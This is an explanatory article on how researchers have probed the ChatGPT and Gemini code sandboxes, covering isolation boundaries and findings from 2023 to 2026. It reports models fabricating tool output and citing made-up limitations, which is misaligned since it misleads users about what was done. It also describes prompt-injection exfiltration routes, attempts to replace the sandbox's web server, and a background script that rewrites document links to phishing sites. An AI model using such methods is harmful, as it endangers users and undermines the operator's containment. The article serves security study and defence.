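# Security researchers' explorations of the ChatGPT and Gemini code execution sandboxes

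## What are the code sandboxes in ChatGPT and Gemini, and why look inside them?

ChatGPT is OpenAI's AI chat service, and Gemini is Google's. Both can answer a question by writing a short program and running it on a computer the company owns. The program runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment where untrusted code can run without reaching the host machine (the underlying computer) or other users' data. OpenAI calls the feature Code Interpreter, and has also called it "Advanced Data Analysis" and "data analysis".

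Most people use the sandboxes for sums and charts. Since 2023, some security researchers have studied the sandboxes themselves. They have had the chatbots list the files on the disk, copied out programs they found there, and tried to infer how OpenAI and Google build and isolate these machines. People disagree about whether the findings amount to security flaws. Much of that disagreement is about which barrier, if any, a finding crosses and who could use it.

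### How the features arrived

OpenAI released Code Interpreter to a small group of users on 23 March 2023 as an alpha, or early test version. The launch post, *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), describes a Python interpreter in a "sandboxed, firewalled execution environment" with some temporary disk space and a session that lasted as long as the chat, up to a time limit. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company began a beta for everyone on ChatGPT Plus, its paid plan, on 6 July 2023 and was calling the tool Advanced Data Analysis by 28 August.

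On 7 June 2023 two Google managers announced "implicit code execution" for Bard, the company's chatbot at the time: Bard would detect prompts that called for computation, write code in the background, run it and use the result in its answer. *Bard is getting better at logic and reasoning* (Krawczyk and Subramanya, 2023) gives as examples finding the prime factors of 15683615 and spelling "Lollipop" backwards. Ordinary code does long division reliably, but a language model does it poorly because it produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next. The managers reported that the feature improved accuracy by about 30% on Google's internal sets of computational word and maths problems.

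Google added charts on 16 November 2023, according to its *Release updates*, and renamed Bard as Gemini on 8 February 2024 (Hsiao, *Bard becomes Gemini*, 2024). On 20 February, subscribers to Gemini Advanced, the paid version, gained the ability to edit and run Python directly in the chat window, and on 21 May they gained the ability to upload spreadsheets for analysis. Running Python directly made exploration much easier. Before that, a user with a particular program had to prompt Bard to run it, and Bard often altered the code.

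### One request from start to finish

*Exploring Google Bard's Data Visualization Feature (Code Interpreter)*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red, describes a simple example. Rehberger typed in budgets of 200, 300 and 400 euros for 2021 to 2023 and asked Bard to plot them. The model wrote about a dozen lines of Python that put the figures into two lists, passed them to matplotlib, a standard charting library, and added a title and axis labels. A separate computer ran the code, and the chart appeared in the chat with a link underneath that opened to show the Python.

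ChatGPT works in much the same way. The fullest account of the steps is *Code Interpreter*, OpenAI's current documentation for programmers who use its models in their own software. The system creates an environment for the code or reuses an active one, then copies in any files that came with the request. The model writes Python, and the environment runs it. If the code fails, the model can rewrite it and retry until it works. The chart ends up as an image file in the environment, and the model's reply includes a reference to that file, which the software uses to display the chart or offer a download. After 20 minutes without use, the environment expires and OpenAI discards everything in it.

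The language model sends code to the sandbox and receives text and files back. Someone who explores the sandbox therefore learns about the machine that runs the Python, but little directly about the model.

Neither step in the exchange includes outbound access, which most computers have and which would let code in the sandbox send data to other machines. A program needs this access to fetch a web page, but could also use it to send a user's spreadsheet to a stranger's server. OpenAI blocked it at launch to prevent AI-generated code from having unintended effects in the outside world, and acknowledged that this made the feature less useful. Users soon found partial substitutes. Simon Willison, a software developer who has written about the feature since its alpha, described uploading Python packages by hand in *Expanding ChatGPT Code Interpreter with Python packages, Deno and Lua*, because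 the sandbox could not download them.

### What lies underneath the program

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls the memory, disk and network, which ordinary programs cannot access directly. To read a file, a program makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel. When the kernel opens the file, it returns a number called a file descriptor, which the program uses in later requests. For example, if `budget.csv` gets number 3, the program's next request is to read from 3. Linux shows each running program's open descriptors in a folder named `fd`, and such folders appear repeatedly in Rehberger's listing of Bard's sandbox.

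A container is a set of processes with its own file system and limited privileges, sharing a machine with other containers. For example, one server could run two customers' Python sessions at once, each with its own files. Programs in a traditional Linux container make system calls directly to the host's kernel, as Google Cloud pointed out when it introduced gVisor, so a flaw in that kernel may let a program escape the container.

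gVisor is Google's open-source answer to this problem. It is a layer that answers a program's system calls itself, so that the program does not deal directly with the host's kernel. gVisor's developers give the example of `getpid`, the call by which a program finds out its own process number. gVisor keeps its own table of the processes in the sandbox, looks up the number there and returns it, and the host's kernel never receives the call.

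The Sentry, the part of gVisor that handles system calls, cannot open files outside the sandbox. According to gVisor's design overview, it passes those requests to a separate process, the Gofer, which can open them. This is in effect a remote procedure call (RPC), a request from one program to another to run a function and return the result. Large companies build much of their internal software out of such calls, often between programs on different machines.

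Vendors do not use these words consistently. OpenAI's documentation defines a container as "a fully sandboxed virtual machine", although a virtual machine, unlike a container, is normally a simulated computer with its own complete kernel. The documentation's wording is therefore weak evidence of how the sandboxes work.

### Three boundaries

The boundary between the sandbox and the host gets the most attention. A sandbox escape occurs when code runs or reads data outside the sandbox meant to confine it. On a shared machine, an escape could expose every customer whose work is running there. Anything a person learns or does without crossing the boundary, such as reading an internal file the company left in the sandbox, is an in-sandbox finding.

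Sandboxes also need to separate one account from another, and that separation can fail even when the host is safe. If a company put two customers in the same sandbox, either could read the other's files without escaping it. This is why gVisor's developers advise running different customers' work in different sandboxes. Rehberger looked for signs of such sharing in Bard. He found no data from earlier sessions and concluded that Google did not seem to reuse its sandboxes. That is a reasonable conclusion, though a few sessions without leftover data cannot rule out occasional reuse.

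The last boundary is between pieces of one user's own data. Someone might upload a payroll file in one chat, ask for a summary of a stranger's web page in another, and want the two kept apart. How well ChatGPT separates them depends on the product. Willison (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Work*, found that the ordinary Chat mode gives every conversation a fresh file system that no other session can reach. ChatGPT Work, a mode for longer tasks that OpenAI announced in July 2026, keeps a folder that all of one user's sessions share. Willison's had 171 subfolders, and an edit made in one session showed up at once in the others. Work's sandbox also has outbound access, apparently to the whole internet unless the user restricts it, while Chat's is still blocked.

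### Who might attack

The most obvious potential attacker is the user, who can ask the chatbot to run whatever commands he likes. He already has his own uploads, so he would target the host, the company's internal files or other people's data.

Another customer could attack across the boundary between accounts, and custom GPTs give that customer an extra way to do so. A custom GPT, a feature OpenAI introduced on 6 November 2023, is a version of ChatGPT that a user sets up with its own instructions, files and connections, and that others can use. Willison, in *32 posts tagged “code-interpreter”*, describes one by Nico Ritschel that fetches Python packages from the internet through an outside service and places them on a disk that Code Interpreter can read. This GPT is benign and useful, but it shows that one customer's GPT can put files into another customer's session. Builders are also at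 risk from users, because they may include files that they don't want users to copy.

In prompt injection, a third party writes text that an AI model reads and follows as if it were the user's instruction, so the third party never logs in to the victim's account. Willison and others independently coined the term in the summer of 2022, according to a passage in *The Economist* that Willison (2025) reproduces. His usual example, which the website Ftrain quotes, is an email to someone whose digital assistant can read the inbox. The email says that the owner wants his latest password-reset messages forwarded to the sender. An assistant that follows this instruction gives the sender access to the owner's accounts.

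Such an attack needs private data that the model can access, hostile text in the model's input, and a way to send the data out. Removing any one of these stops the theft, and the way out is often the easiest to remove. Willison makes this argument for network isolation in *Claude Code for web*, which discusses a similar product from Anthropic. Blocking outbound access therefore protects both users from third parties and the outside world from stray code.

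The block also has to cover less obvious routes. In January 2026 Willison noticed that ChatGPT had gained a tool for downloading files from the web into the sandbox. A web address can carry data, so an injected instruction might tell the model to download a file from the attacker's site using an address that contains the user's secrets. Willison tried to make ChatGPT build such an address, and the tool rejected it because it had not already appeared in the conversation. In Willison (2026), *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, he judged the feature probably safe but wondered whether it would withstand a more experienced attacker.

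### Why running commands is normal use

To a newcomer, a screenshot of a stranger running commands on Google's or OpenAI's computers probably looks like a break-in, as it would be on an ordinary web server. Visitors to a shop's website can request pages and fill in forms, but only the owner decides which programs run. A visitor who finds a way to run their own commands has what security people call remote code execution, and can read whatever the server can read, often including the customer database and the passwords to other systems. A sandbox around the server limits the damage, but gVisor's developers, discussing such a flaw in a website's PHP code, note that the intruder still gets everything the sandbox has permission to reach.

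Code Interpreter lets users run code on a machine that OpenAI provides for that purpose and that normally holds the user's own files. Listing the contents of the disk requires the same permission as drawing a chart. Even gVisor, which is designed to confine programs, lets a program read and write the files in its container and do most of what it could do in a standard container, according to gVisor's *Security Model*. OpenAI's bug bounty rules, as Willison quotes them in *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty*, accordingly treat running code inside the sandbox as an intended feature.

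The files researchers find in these sandboxes can look more alarming than they are. For example, Bard's sandbox contained `/etc/passwd`, a file that nearly every Linux system has. Despite its name, it normally lists accounts without their passwords.

All of this assumes that the company has left nothing in the sandbox that the user should not have. A working password to an internal system would be a serious problem even if reading it took only one ordinary command. Outsiders have few ways to test this assumption other than looking inside the sandbox.

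### What draws people in

Some users look inside the sandboxes partly to find out what they are paying for, because the official documentation is thin. Willison said in 2024 that OpenAI's bounty rules described Code Interpreter better than its official documentation did. In January 2026, while asking about air quality in Los Angeles, he found that the sandbox could now run Bash commands (typed instructions to the operating system), execute programs in ten more languages and install extra packages through an internal OpenAI server. He could find no documentation for any of this. By August, installing packages no longer seemed to work in Chat, and he complained about the lack of a proper record of changes.

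Bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders who report security flaws, also give researchers a financial reason to look for escapes and leaks. Merely running code in the sandbox does not qualify for a reward.

Curiosity is also a big part of why researchers explore these sandboxes. Once Rehberger saw that Bard could draw a chart with Python, he wanted to know what else was on the machine. He found some unfamiliar programs and a folder whose name he could not explain, but nothing security-sensitive and no way to reach other users' data. He called the exercise "pretty fun" and asked readers to share anything new they discovered.

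## How can anyone explore a computer through a chatbot and trust the result?

A user can explore one of these sandboxes just by typing requests into the chat. But the model handles both the request and the output, so it can alter the user's code, refuse to run anything, or make up a believable list of files without checking the disk.

### Getting code to run

A plain request is often enough. In *Prompt Injecting Your Way To Shell*, Marco Figueroa (2024) expected ChatGPT to explain the Linux command `ls /`, which lists the contents of a disk's top folder, instead of running it. He typed "list files /" and got the listing.

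Others start with exact code. The blog post *Secrets of the ChatGPT Linux system* (2024) begins by having ChatGPT run `whoami`, which prints the current user's name, through `os.popen`, a Python function that passes a command to the operating system. After a few commands had worked, describing the goal was enough, and sometimes worked better than specifying the code. The sandbox lacked the usual commands for showing a machine's network address, but when asked to find its own address, ChatGPT wrote Python that did so. The same approach revealed which network connections were open. Removing a command does little to hide information if Python can get it another way.

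Uploading a long program as a file is safer because the model doesn't have to retype it. Figueroa uploaded a small Python script and had ChatGPT run it. *Secrets of the ChatGPT Linux system* describes uploading a compiled program for ordinary PC processors, which ran on the first attempt. The Python packages that Willison uploaded also worked, but only until that chat ended.

Gemini subscribers can also keep the model from changing their code by editing and running it directly in the web page.

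The work can be slow. *Secrets of the ChatGPT Linux system* took several sittings because its author kept reaching the usage limit and having to wait a few hours. A year earlier, GPT-4 users were limited to 25 messages every three hours, and the experiments in *Jailbreaking GPT-4's code interpreter*, a post on the forum LessWrong, took about 20 hours.

### Getting results out

A chatbot can print a short file in the chat, but the chat cuts off long output. *Secrets of the ChatGPT Linux system* describes retrieving a 28,197-byte file from ChatGPT's sandbox about 5,000 bytes at a time and pasting the pieces together by hand. It also describes a simpler method, discovered later, in which ChatGPT wrote Python to copy the file into `/mnt/data`, the folder for uploads and results, and gave a link to download it.

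A download is also better evidence than a copy of the file in the model's reply, because the model generates that text again and may drop or change something. The download link delivers the stored bytes without passing them through the model.

If the user can't download a file, they have to convert it into something the chat can display. Compiled programs contain bytes that don't correspond to printable characters. Base64, a standard encoding, represents every three bytes as four ordinary characters. This makes the file about a third longer, but the user can copy it as text, in pieces if necessary, and decode it on their own computer. Researchers copied a large Google program out of Gemini's sandbox, and an earlier explorer got text out of Bard by drawing it on charts.

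### When the model makes it up

In December 2022, before ChatGPT had any code sandbox, Jonas Degrave told it to behave like a Linux terminal and typed commands. The replies looked real, and Degrave even created a file on the imaginary machine and read it back. Willison (2022), in *Building A Virtual Machine inside ChatGPT*, wrote that by the end the model was hallucinating (confidently inventing) responses from imagined versions of itself. A session can therefore be detailed and consistent even when no real computer is running the commands.

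Invented output became harder to spot once there was a real sandbox, because real and invented output could now appear in the same chat. In *Did GPT-4 Code Interpreter Escape From Its Sandbox?* (2023), Jack Ivers described uploading four PDF templates for business proposals and asking GPT-4 to merge them. About a third of the way through a long chat, the model briefly described one file as having German content, then described all four as documents about AI research. Ivers searched the web and found the source of two of these documents on research sites.

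Ivers thought the documents might have come from another customer's sandbox, from the model itself, or from sample data in a Python package. In one or two cases, the strange document's author had a name similar to the file name or author of the document he had uploaded, so he wondered whether two customers' files had collided in shared storage.

Ivers then discussed the claim with Willison and retracted it. They concluded that GPT-4 had used the file names to connect his uploads with documents from its training data. The text was real in at least two cases, but GPT-4 wrongly attributed it to his files. The similar names fit this explanation as well as they fit a collision, and training data is a likely source because two of the documents were on public websites. Still, the retraction rests on which explanation is more plausible. Ivers could have tested the claim directly by having Python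 print each PDF's size and first page and comparing them with the originals.

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi (2026) built 1,024 tasks in which a model had to look something up with a tool that never returned a usable result. In 14.1% of responses, the model either stated a value that the tool's output couldn't support or declined by citing a made-up rule or limitation. This never happened when the tool returned an error. When the tool returned an "ok" status with an empty, outdated or garbled value, the rate reached 45.3%. The tasks involved lookups in company systems, not code sandboxes, but the results suggest that an explorer should be more suspicious of a chatbot's answer after a command quietly returns nothing than after one fails with an error message.

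Whether a tool runs also depends on the software around the model. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined runs in which 13 models, most of them old by now, had reached a wrong answer. The share with fabricated tool use ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 42.5% for a small open model, Hermes 3. In 469 of the commercial models' wrong runs, no tool ran. In 462 of these, the model had written its tool request and final answer together, and the software accepted the answer and stopped before running the tool. One model, Qwen2.5-14B, called tools in 61% of runs under this software and 93.5% under a different interface. These figures therefore don't show how often ChatGPT or Gemini invents a file listing.

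Models also wrongly deny that they can do things. *Jailbreaking GPT-4's code interpreter* gives the example of `time.sleep()`, a Python function that makes a program wait. GPT-4 said the sandbox ignored it. When the user persuaded GPT-4 to run the function anyway, the program waited for the right length of time, but GPT-4 attributed this to an error until the user showed by experiment that the function worked. GPT-4 also said it couldn't run system commands or read files outside `/mnt/data`, and then did both.

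A commenter who had helped build the feature replied that the model was "not a very good source of information about its own limitations and capabilities". Some of the restrictions the model described were instructions meant to stop it from making a mess of the machine, and the sandbox did not enforce them. The post's author had never seen the instructions directly and expected at least a third of the rules GPT-4 had listed to be hallucinations.

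Refusals can also depend on chance. In 2024 ChatGPT sometimes declined to run `whoami` "for security reasons", and *Secrets of the ChatGPT Linux system* describes opening new chats until ChatGPT ran the command.

### Telling real output from invention

The most useful habit is to read the code and its raw output instead of relying on the model's reply. In ChatGPT, clicking a label such as "Thought for 32s" opens an Activity panel with a log of what ran. Willison wrote in January 2026 that the main window might describe a command that never ran, but that the model can't fake these logs. When he asked it to install and demonstrate a fun package, the reply showed a successful result with an ASCII drawing of a cow and mentioned no problems. The log showed that the package's folder was missing after the first attempt and that ChatGPT had to run the installation again.

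The user has to confirm that code ran and also read it. The program `print("bin etc home")` runs, but it prints a directory listing that the model made up. Readers of someone else's exploration may not be able to check the code, because a shared chat can leave out the log. Willison had to post a screenshot of one such log.

Repeating a request in a fresh chat helps because the earlier conversation can't influence the answer. 0DIN, which pays for reports of flaws in AI models and published Figueroa's post, said in an online discussion that it enters the same specific prompt from a different account. If half of the answer is the same, it concludes that the answer is not a hallucination.

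Agreement between two file listings is often weak evidence that they are real. Almost every Linux system has folders named `bin`, `etc` and `home`, so two invented listings could easily agree on half their contents. Agreement is much stronger evidence when it covers something unpredictable, such as the exact size of an oddly named file.

A better approach is to ask for something the model can't guess. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) used a "Hallucination Test" of this kind to find out whether apps built on language models could really run code. Their example in *LLM4Shell* asks for the SHA-256 hash of `gdyagyduwegyu32437237`. A hash is a kind of fingerprint computed from data. SHA-256 produces 64 characters, each with 16 possible values, and changing one letter of the input changes the result completely. The string needs to be random because a model could have memorized the hash of a common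 word. The hash of "hello", for example, starts with `2cf24dba` and appears on many web pages.

The same idea can check a file listing. Suppose a user wants to see what is in `/home`. They could ask ChatGPT to run this program exactly as written:

```python
import subprocess, hashlib
out = subprocess.run(["ls", "-la", "/home"],
                     capture_output=True, text=True).stdout.strip()
print(out)
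print(hashlib.sha256(out.encode()).hexdigest())
```

The program collects the listing and prints it with its hash. The user copies the listing from the reply and computes its hash on their own computer. If the model had invented both the listing and the hash, the chance of even the first eight characters of the two hashes matching would be about one in 4.3 billion. If the hashes match and the log shows that this code ran, the user has the listing exactly as the program received it. A mismatch doesn't prove that the model invented the listing, because losing a single space while copying also changes the hash.

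Evidence from outside the chat is even harder to fake. To test ChatGPT's download tool, Willison had it fetch a file from a server that kept logs. The server recorded a request, labeled as ChatGPT, from an address in Microsoft's cloud in Des Moines, Iowa. This proves that the download request was real, but not that the sandbox is in Iowa, since a separate OpenAI service may have fetched the file and passed it on. Even a clock can serve as an outside check, as it did with `time.sleep()`.

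Explorers can also compare their findings with other people's. *Secrets of the ChatGPT Linux system* describes a web search, made after the first session, for the text of a README file from the sandbox. The search found the same text in the LessWrong post from the previous summer. Two people had found it about a year apart, which is good evidence that the file existed. But once someone publishes a listing, later models may train on it and repeat it from memory, much as GPT-4 apparently did with Ivers's research papers. A match with an old post is therefore most useful alongside a log of the code that read the file.

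### What a genuine result leaves open

A command can really run and still return a false answer. In 2024, the standard command for checking disk space reported 8 exabytes, or eight million terabytes, in ChatGPT's sandbox. The author who ran it reasonably assumed that this was some sort of virtual disk and that OpenAI wouldn't let anyone fill it. The reported disk size also differed from the practical limit in the 2023 experiments, where two sessions crashed at around 90 GB. The checks above can show that a number came from the sandbox, but not that it accurately describes the physical machine.

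Results from one session may not hold in another. *Jailbreaking GPT-4's code interpreter* found at least 85 GB of storage on some machines and about 50 GB on others, and OpenAI determined which machine a user got. Willison at first suspected that the features he found in January 2026 were a limited preview, so he repeated some experiments from a free account. They worked there too, which made a preview unlikely, but two accounts aren't enough to show that every user had the features, and one feature was apparently gone by August. A listing is hard to compare with others unless it gives the date and names the product.

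Failed attempts are especially easy to misread. In 2023 the `ping` command, which tests whether another computer can be reached, returned an error in ChatGPT's sandbox only because OpenAI had left the program out. Python packages could send the same kind of test, and their failure to connect suggested that the network was blocked. In 2024 a researcher tried public websites, a guessed gateway address and the machine that was sending code to the sandbox, and couldn't connect to any of them. The researcher concluded that there was basically no outside access, but encouraged readers to look for anything the search had missed.

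## What did explorers find inside ChatGPT's sandbox?

Explorers found a fairly ordinary Linux machine and a small web application that OpenAI wrote to run code on it. None reported escaping the sandbox. The machine changed so much between 2023 and 2026 that a finding from one year is often wrong for the next.

### A large machine in 2023

The experiments in *Jailbreaking GPT-4's code interpreter* date from early to mid May 2023, when only some users had the feature. The author admitted to knowing little about cybersecurity and got much of the necessary advice from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The author asked GPT-4 what rules it followed, then tried to get it to break them. GPT-4 listed limits on where it could read, write and delete files, on system commands, on computing resources and on carrying data between conversations, and the author got past all of them.

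A commenter who looked in the sandbox's system files reported an Intel Xeon server processor with 16 cores, 54.93 GB of memory and a Linux kernel version from 2016. The author timed file writes at about 0.3 GB per second on average, with a maximum of around 1 GB per second, and took this as a clue to the type of storage in OpenAI's data center.

Another commenter doubted that the machine had all the memory it reported. He suspected that if every sandbox on the same host tried to use its 54 GB at once, the host would run short and start moving data to disk. His doubt is reasonable, because cloud companies often promise more memory than they have, knowing that customers rarely use their full share. The writing speed is somewhat better evidence, since the data had to be written somewhere, but it also depends on what other customers are doing.

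OpenAI stopped each Python process after 120 seconds, and a process could write only about 12 GB. But GPT-4 could run several processes one after another in a single reply, so the author got around both limits and wrote more than 80 GB within minutes. The commenter who had helped build the feature replied that such limits were mainly meant to stop users from accidentally jamming their own machines, and that OpenAI had other controls outside the sandbox that users couldn't see.

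The author also estimated how many sandboxes OpenAI could run at once from the way it assigned network addresses. If every sandbox gets an address from the same block, the size of the block sets a maximum. For example, a block of all the addresses that start with 10.230 has 65,536 of them. This kind of estimate is very rough because companies can reuse the same private addresses in separate networks, so the real maximum could be many times higher.

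Later explorers built on the discovery of a hidden folder with "internal" in its name. The folder held a file that showed how the sandbox handled requests from OpenAI's other computers. The author worried that attackers could study this code for flaws. But OpenAI had explained in a README file in the sandbox that "we allocate a sandboxed Unix OS just for you" and that it expected users to see and modify files. The person who had helped build the feature said that nothing in the sandbox was private, including the code OpenAI used to run the service. Several commenters agreed, and one pointed out that anyone could do the same things on a rented cloud computer.

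The author saved a file called `hello_user_2.txt` in one conversation and read it in another, although GPT-4 had said that sessions were isolated. The author attributed this to OpenAI sometimes giving a user the same machine again without resetting it. The person from OpenAI said that each user had at most one sandbox, so chats running at the same time shared a disk. They called the behavior "a bit surprising" but said it had no security impact.

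That is true only if no chat contains a prompt injection, which could make ChatGPT read files from the other chats. The author saw no sign of a second user on the same machine, and no file survived a reset.

### Adding languages by hand

On 30 April 2023, Willison found a way to add software that the sandbox lacked. The Python packages he uploaded sometimes needed other packages, which he also had to upload unless OpenAI had already installed them. He then tried Deno, a program that runs JavaScript and comes as a single file. ChatGPT unzipped it, marked it as executable and checked its version number, 1.33.1. Willison reported that ChatGPT could then write and run JavaScript in that chat.

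Lua, another programming language, took more work. A compiled program runs only on the type of processor it was built for, and usually needs compatible system libraries. Willison asked ChatGPT questions and watched the code it ran to work out that the sandbox used Ubuntu 20.04.5, a version of Linux, on an x86-64 processor. His Mac had a different type of processor, so he ran Ubuntu 20.04 on it in a container that imitated an x86-64 processor, installed Lua there and copied out the compiled program.

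The copy worked in ChatGPT, which used it to draw a Mandelbrot fractal out of asterisks. This also tested what Willison had learned about the machine, because a program built for the wrong processor would not have started. He built a 38.9 MB copy of PHP in a similar way. ChatGPT often responded that it couldn't run uploaded programs, but he found that it usually ran them if he kept asking.

### The program behind the sandbox

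*Secrets of the ChatGPT Linux system* reports that by June 2024 the machine had two processors and 1 GB of memory, where the earlier commenter had seen 16 cores and about 55 GB. Debian 12 had replaced Ubuntu. The feature's builder at OpenAI had said in 2023 that the resources were generous because the feature was still in development, and that the limits would change.

The author read the operating system, processor and memory details from standard system files. Network settings suggested that the sandbox ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The author inferred from the environment variables (named settings that programs can read) that the sandbox probably used Kubernetes, which is software for managing containers across many computers.

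A list of running processes was the most useful result. It contained very little:

- `tini`, a small program that starts first in a container and looks after the other processes.
- `uvicorn`, a web server for Python applications.
- Three IPython kernels. Each is a Python process that waits for code, runs it and remembers the variables for next time. It has nothing to do with the kernel of the operating system.

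The author didn't know why there were three kernels. One guess was that ChatGPT used the other two for background jobs, such as choosing a title for the chat. All the processes belonged to a user named `sandbox`. According to OpenAI's bounty rules, as Willison quotes them, that username is a sign that code is still inside the sandbox.

The web server was puzzling because the sandbox couldn't connect to anything. The author had ChatGPT list the open network connections and found that a machine at 10.230.1.112 had connected to the server from outside. This suggested that OpenAI's other computers could connect to the sandbox to deliver code, while a firewall blocked outgoing connections.

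The process list also showed the name of the web application, `user_machine`. A search for that name led to the folder `/home/sandbox/.openai_internal/user_machine/`, which contained two important files, `app.py` and `routes.py`. `app.py` was about 650 lines long and had large blank spaces where comments would normally be, so OpenAI had probably blanked out the comments.

The code showed which requests the outside computer could send to the sandbox. The computer could check that the sandbox was running, upload a file of up to 1 GB, check whether a file existed, or download one. It could start a kernel, shut it down, or check how much time the kernel had left. It could also open a channel for sending code to a kernel and receiving the output.

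The source code doesn't show when ChatGPT uses each operation, and the author marked guesses about this as guesses. For example, ChatGPT presumably uses the upload operation when a user attaches a file, but OpenAI could also put the file in `/mnt/data`, where it appears, by connecting the same storage to another machine. The sandbox also attached an identifier to its replies, possibly to avoid mixing up two users' sandboxes. The only possible bug the author found was that one function added a slash to the start of a file path and a similar one didn't.

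The most ambitious experiment was an attempt to replace the web application. A modified version could send malicious replies to OpenAI's computer, which might provide a way out of the sandbox if that computer had a flaw in how it handled replies. Editing the file looked easy, but the change would only take effect when `uvicorn` restarted. As soon as `uvicorn` stopped, `tini` shut down the whole environment, which then came back with the original files.

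The author tried sending `uvicorn` a signal that might make it reload without stopping, and tried pausing `tini` so that it wouldn't detect `uvicorn` stopping. The environment reset both times. The pause may have failed, or a system outside the sandbox may have closed it when its kernels disappeared. The author still thought it should be possible to replace `uvicorn`, but didn't get far enough to test whether OpenAI's computer would mishandle a malicious reply.

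The shared disk from 2023 seemed to be gone. When the author opened two chats at the same time and wrote a file to `/mnt/data` in one, the file did not appear in the other.

A few days earlier, on 10 June 2024, Willison had set up a program to track such changes automatically. *Scraping Code Interpreter* (simonw, 2024), published under his GitHub username, describes how the program tries to copy the sandbox's internal files every day and saves any differences. The repository covers OpenAI's visible code and the list of installed packages. Daily copies give each change an approximate date, which a single listing can't do. However, the program reaches the sandbox through the Assistants API, a service for software developers, so a change there may not reach ChatGPT users on the same day, or at all.

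### Figueroa's investigation

Marco Figueroa, who managed bug bounty programs for generative AI at Mozilla, came across the sandbox by accident in May 2024. He had asked ChatGPT to reorganize some Python code, and it replied with a "directory not found" error. A model that only writes text has no directories to search, so he suspected that ChatGPT had tried to run the code on a real machine.

Figueroa's request "list files /" returned standard Linux folders such as `bin`, `dev`, `tmp` and `sys`, according to Dark Reading's *ChatGPT Exposes Its Instructions, Knowledge & OS Files*. He identified the system as Debian Bookworm (Debian 12), which matches what *Secrets of the ChatGPT Linux system* had reported.

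He then found `/home/sandbox/.openai_internal/`. In his November 2024 post, he calls the folder "a backstage pass into the machine's inner workings", but says little about what the files do. The June account has more detail on how the web application works.

Figueroa gave more detail about handling files. The demonstration in Figueroa goes as follows:

1. He uploaded a script called `Marco hello_world.py` and asked ChatGPT to put it in `/mnt/data`.
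2. He asked ChatGPT to run it. ChatGPT read the file and passed its contents to `exec()`, a Python function that runs text as code. The script printed "Hello, World!"
3. He asked ChatGPT to move the script to `/home/sandbox/`, which it did with an ordinary Python function for moving files.
4. He listed that folder and saw the script next to `.bashrc` and `.profile`, two settings files that are common in Linux home folders.

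ChatGPT could change files outside `/mnt/data`, as it could in 2023. But BleepingComputer tried similar commands and reported in *ChatGPT allows access to underlying sandbox OS playbook data* that the sandbox did not give access to certain sensitive folders.

Figueroa shared a chat, opened it from a different account, and found that the second account could access a file in the folder where he had stored it. This is his most interesting observation, but his post gives it only a few sentences and a screenshot, and doesn't explain how it happened.

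Both accounts may have been connected to the same running sandbox, which would be serious because the recipient might be able to change the owner's files or see ones added later. Alternatively, OpenAI may have saved a copy of the file with the shared chat and given it to the recipient. This would be much more ordinary, although people who share a chat may not realize that they are also sharing its files. Changing the file from one account and checking it from the other would have helped distinguish between these explanations. In either case, the owner had chosen to share the chat, so the observation doesn't show that strangers could reach files in unshared chats.

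Some descriptions of this investigation are misleading. Figueroa called his requests "prompt injection", but he typed them himself, and no third party was involved. Dark Reading wrote that users could reach the inner workings of the language model, but the model isn't in the sandbox. Figueroa also extracted instructions and files from custom GPTs, which is a separate matter. OpenAI told Dark Reading that his research contained "technical inaccuracies", but didn't say at the time what they were.

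### How the parts fit together

In 2025 Sean Park, a researcher at the security company Trend Micro, used the same clues to reconstruct the path a piece of code takes. He describes in *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities* how he got the web application's source code by having ChatGPT compress the folder into a single file and offer it for download, which was much easier than copying it out in pieces.

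Suppose a user uploads a spreadsheet of sales and asks for the total. In Park's reconstruction, this is what happens:

1. An OpenAI computer outside the sandbox, which Park calls the API server, receives the question and involves the language model. The model writes a few lines of Python.
2. The API server sends the Python to the web application in the sandbox. It uses a WebSocket, which is a connection that stays open so that both sides can send messages.
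3. The web application passes the code to a Jupyter kernel, which is the same kind of process as the IPython kernels in the 2024 list. `uvicorn` runs the web application, which uses FastAPI, a Python toolkit for building web services.
4. The kernel opens the spreadsheet in `/mnt/data`, adds up the sales and returns the total. If the code fails, it returns an error message instead.
5. The web application sends the result back to the API server, and the answer appears in the chat.

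Park had good evidence for the steps inside the sandbox, because he could see both the list of processes and the source code. He inferred the arrangement outside from how the web application communicates. The application must communicate with some computer at OpenAI, and the 2024 explorer had seen one connected, but OpenAI could have several machines where Park's diagram shows one.

Park used the same chain to explain a failure. In June 2024 he uploaded an Excel file that contained normal data and a link in one cell. ChatGPT displayed only a general message that it couldn't show the reply. In December the same file produced a specific error, which ChatGPT handled properly. Park believes the kernel's error message passed through the web application in a form that the API server didn't expect, and that OpenAI later fixed the problem.

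The behavior did change, but Park's explanation is mostly a guess. He couldn't see the API server, and he lists several things that could have gone wrong at each step. He calls the problem a vulnerability, and it does show that a file in the sandbox could cause problems for software outside it. He didn't show that anyone could use it to run code or read data outside the sandbox.

His other demonstration stayed inside the sandbox and is more worrying for ordinary users. Code can start a background process that keeps running after ChatGPT has replied. Park had ChatGPT create a program called `helper.py` that watched `/mnt/data` for Word and Excel files and replaced every link in them with one he had chosen. If a prompt injection started such a program, a user might upload a report, ask for some edits, and download a version with links to a phishing site. The program would stop when the session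 ended, but a session could last several hours. Blocking outbound access wouldn't prevent this, because the user downloads the altered file themselves.

Sources disagree about who could change the web application. *Jailbreaking GPT-4's code interpreter* reported in 2023 that the file was read-only. In June 2024 the server ran as the ordinary `sandbox` user, and its files seemed easy to edit. One suggestion was that OpenAI could hide the source by giving the application a separate user account. Park writes that only root, the administrator account, had access to the folder, but he also shows ChatGPT copying its contents. Perhaps root owned the files and other users could read but not change them. OpenAI may also have changed the permissions between these dates.

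Park also found that Canvas, a ChatGPT feature for editing text and code, runs Python on the user's own computer instead of OpenAI's. It uses Pyodide, a version of Python that works inside a web browser. A screenshot of its home folder, `/home/pyodide`, therefore gives no information about OpenAI's machines. Canvas also had internet access, which the sandbox on OpenAI's computers lacked, so a successful connection from Canvas doesn't mean that the sandbox had gained access.

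### What had changed by January 2026

By about December 2025, explorers were finding folders that no earlier account mentions. SourcePulse's *oai-skills* describes an archive of `/home/oai/skills` that Elias Judin obtained by prompting ChatGPT. Skills are sets of instructions and supporting files that a model can consult for a particular type of task.

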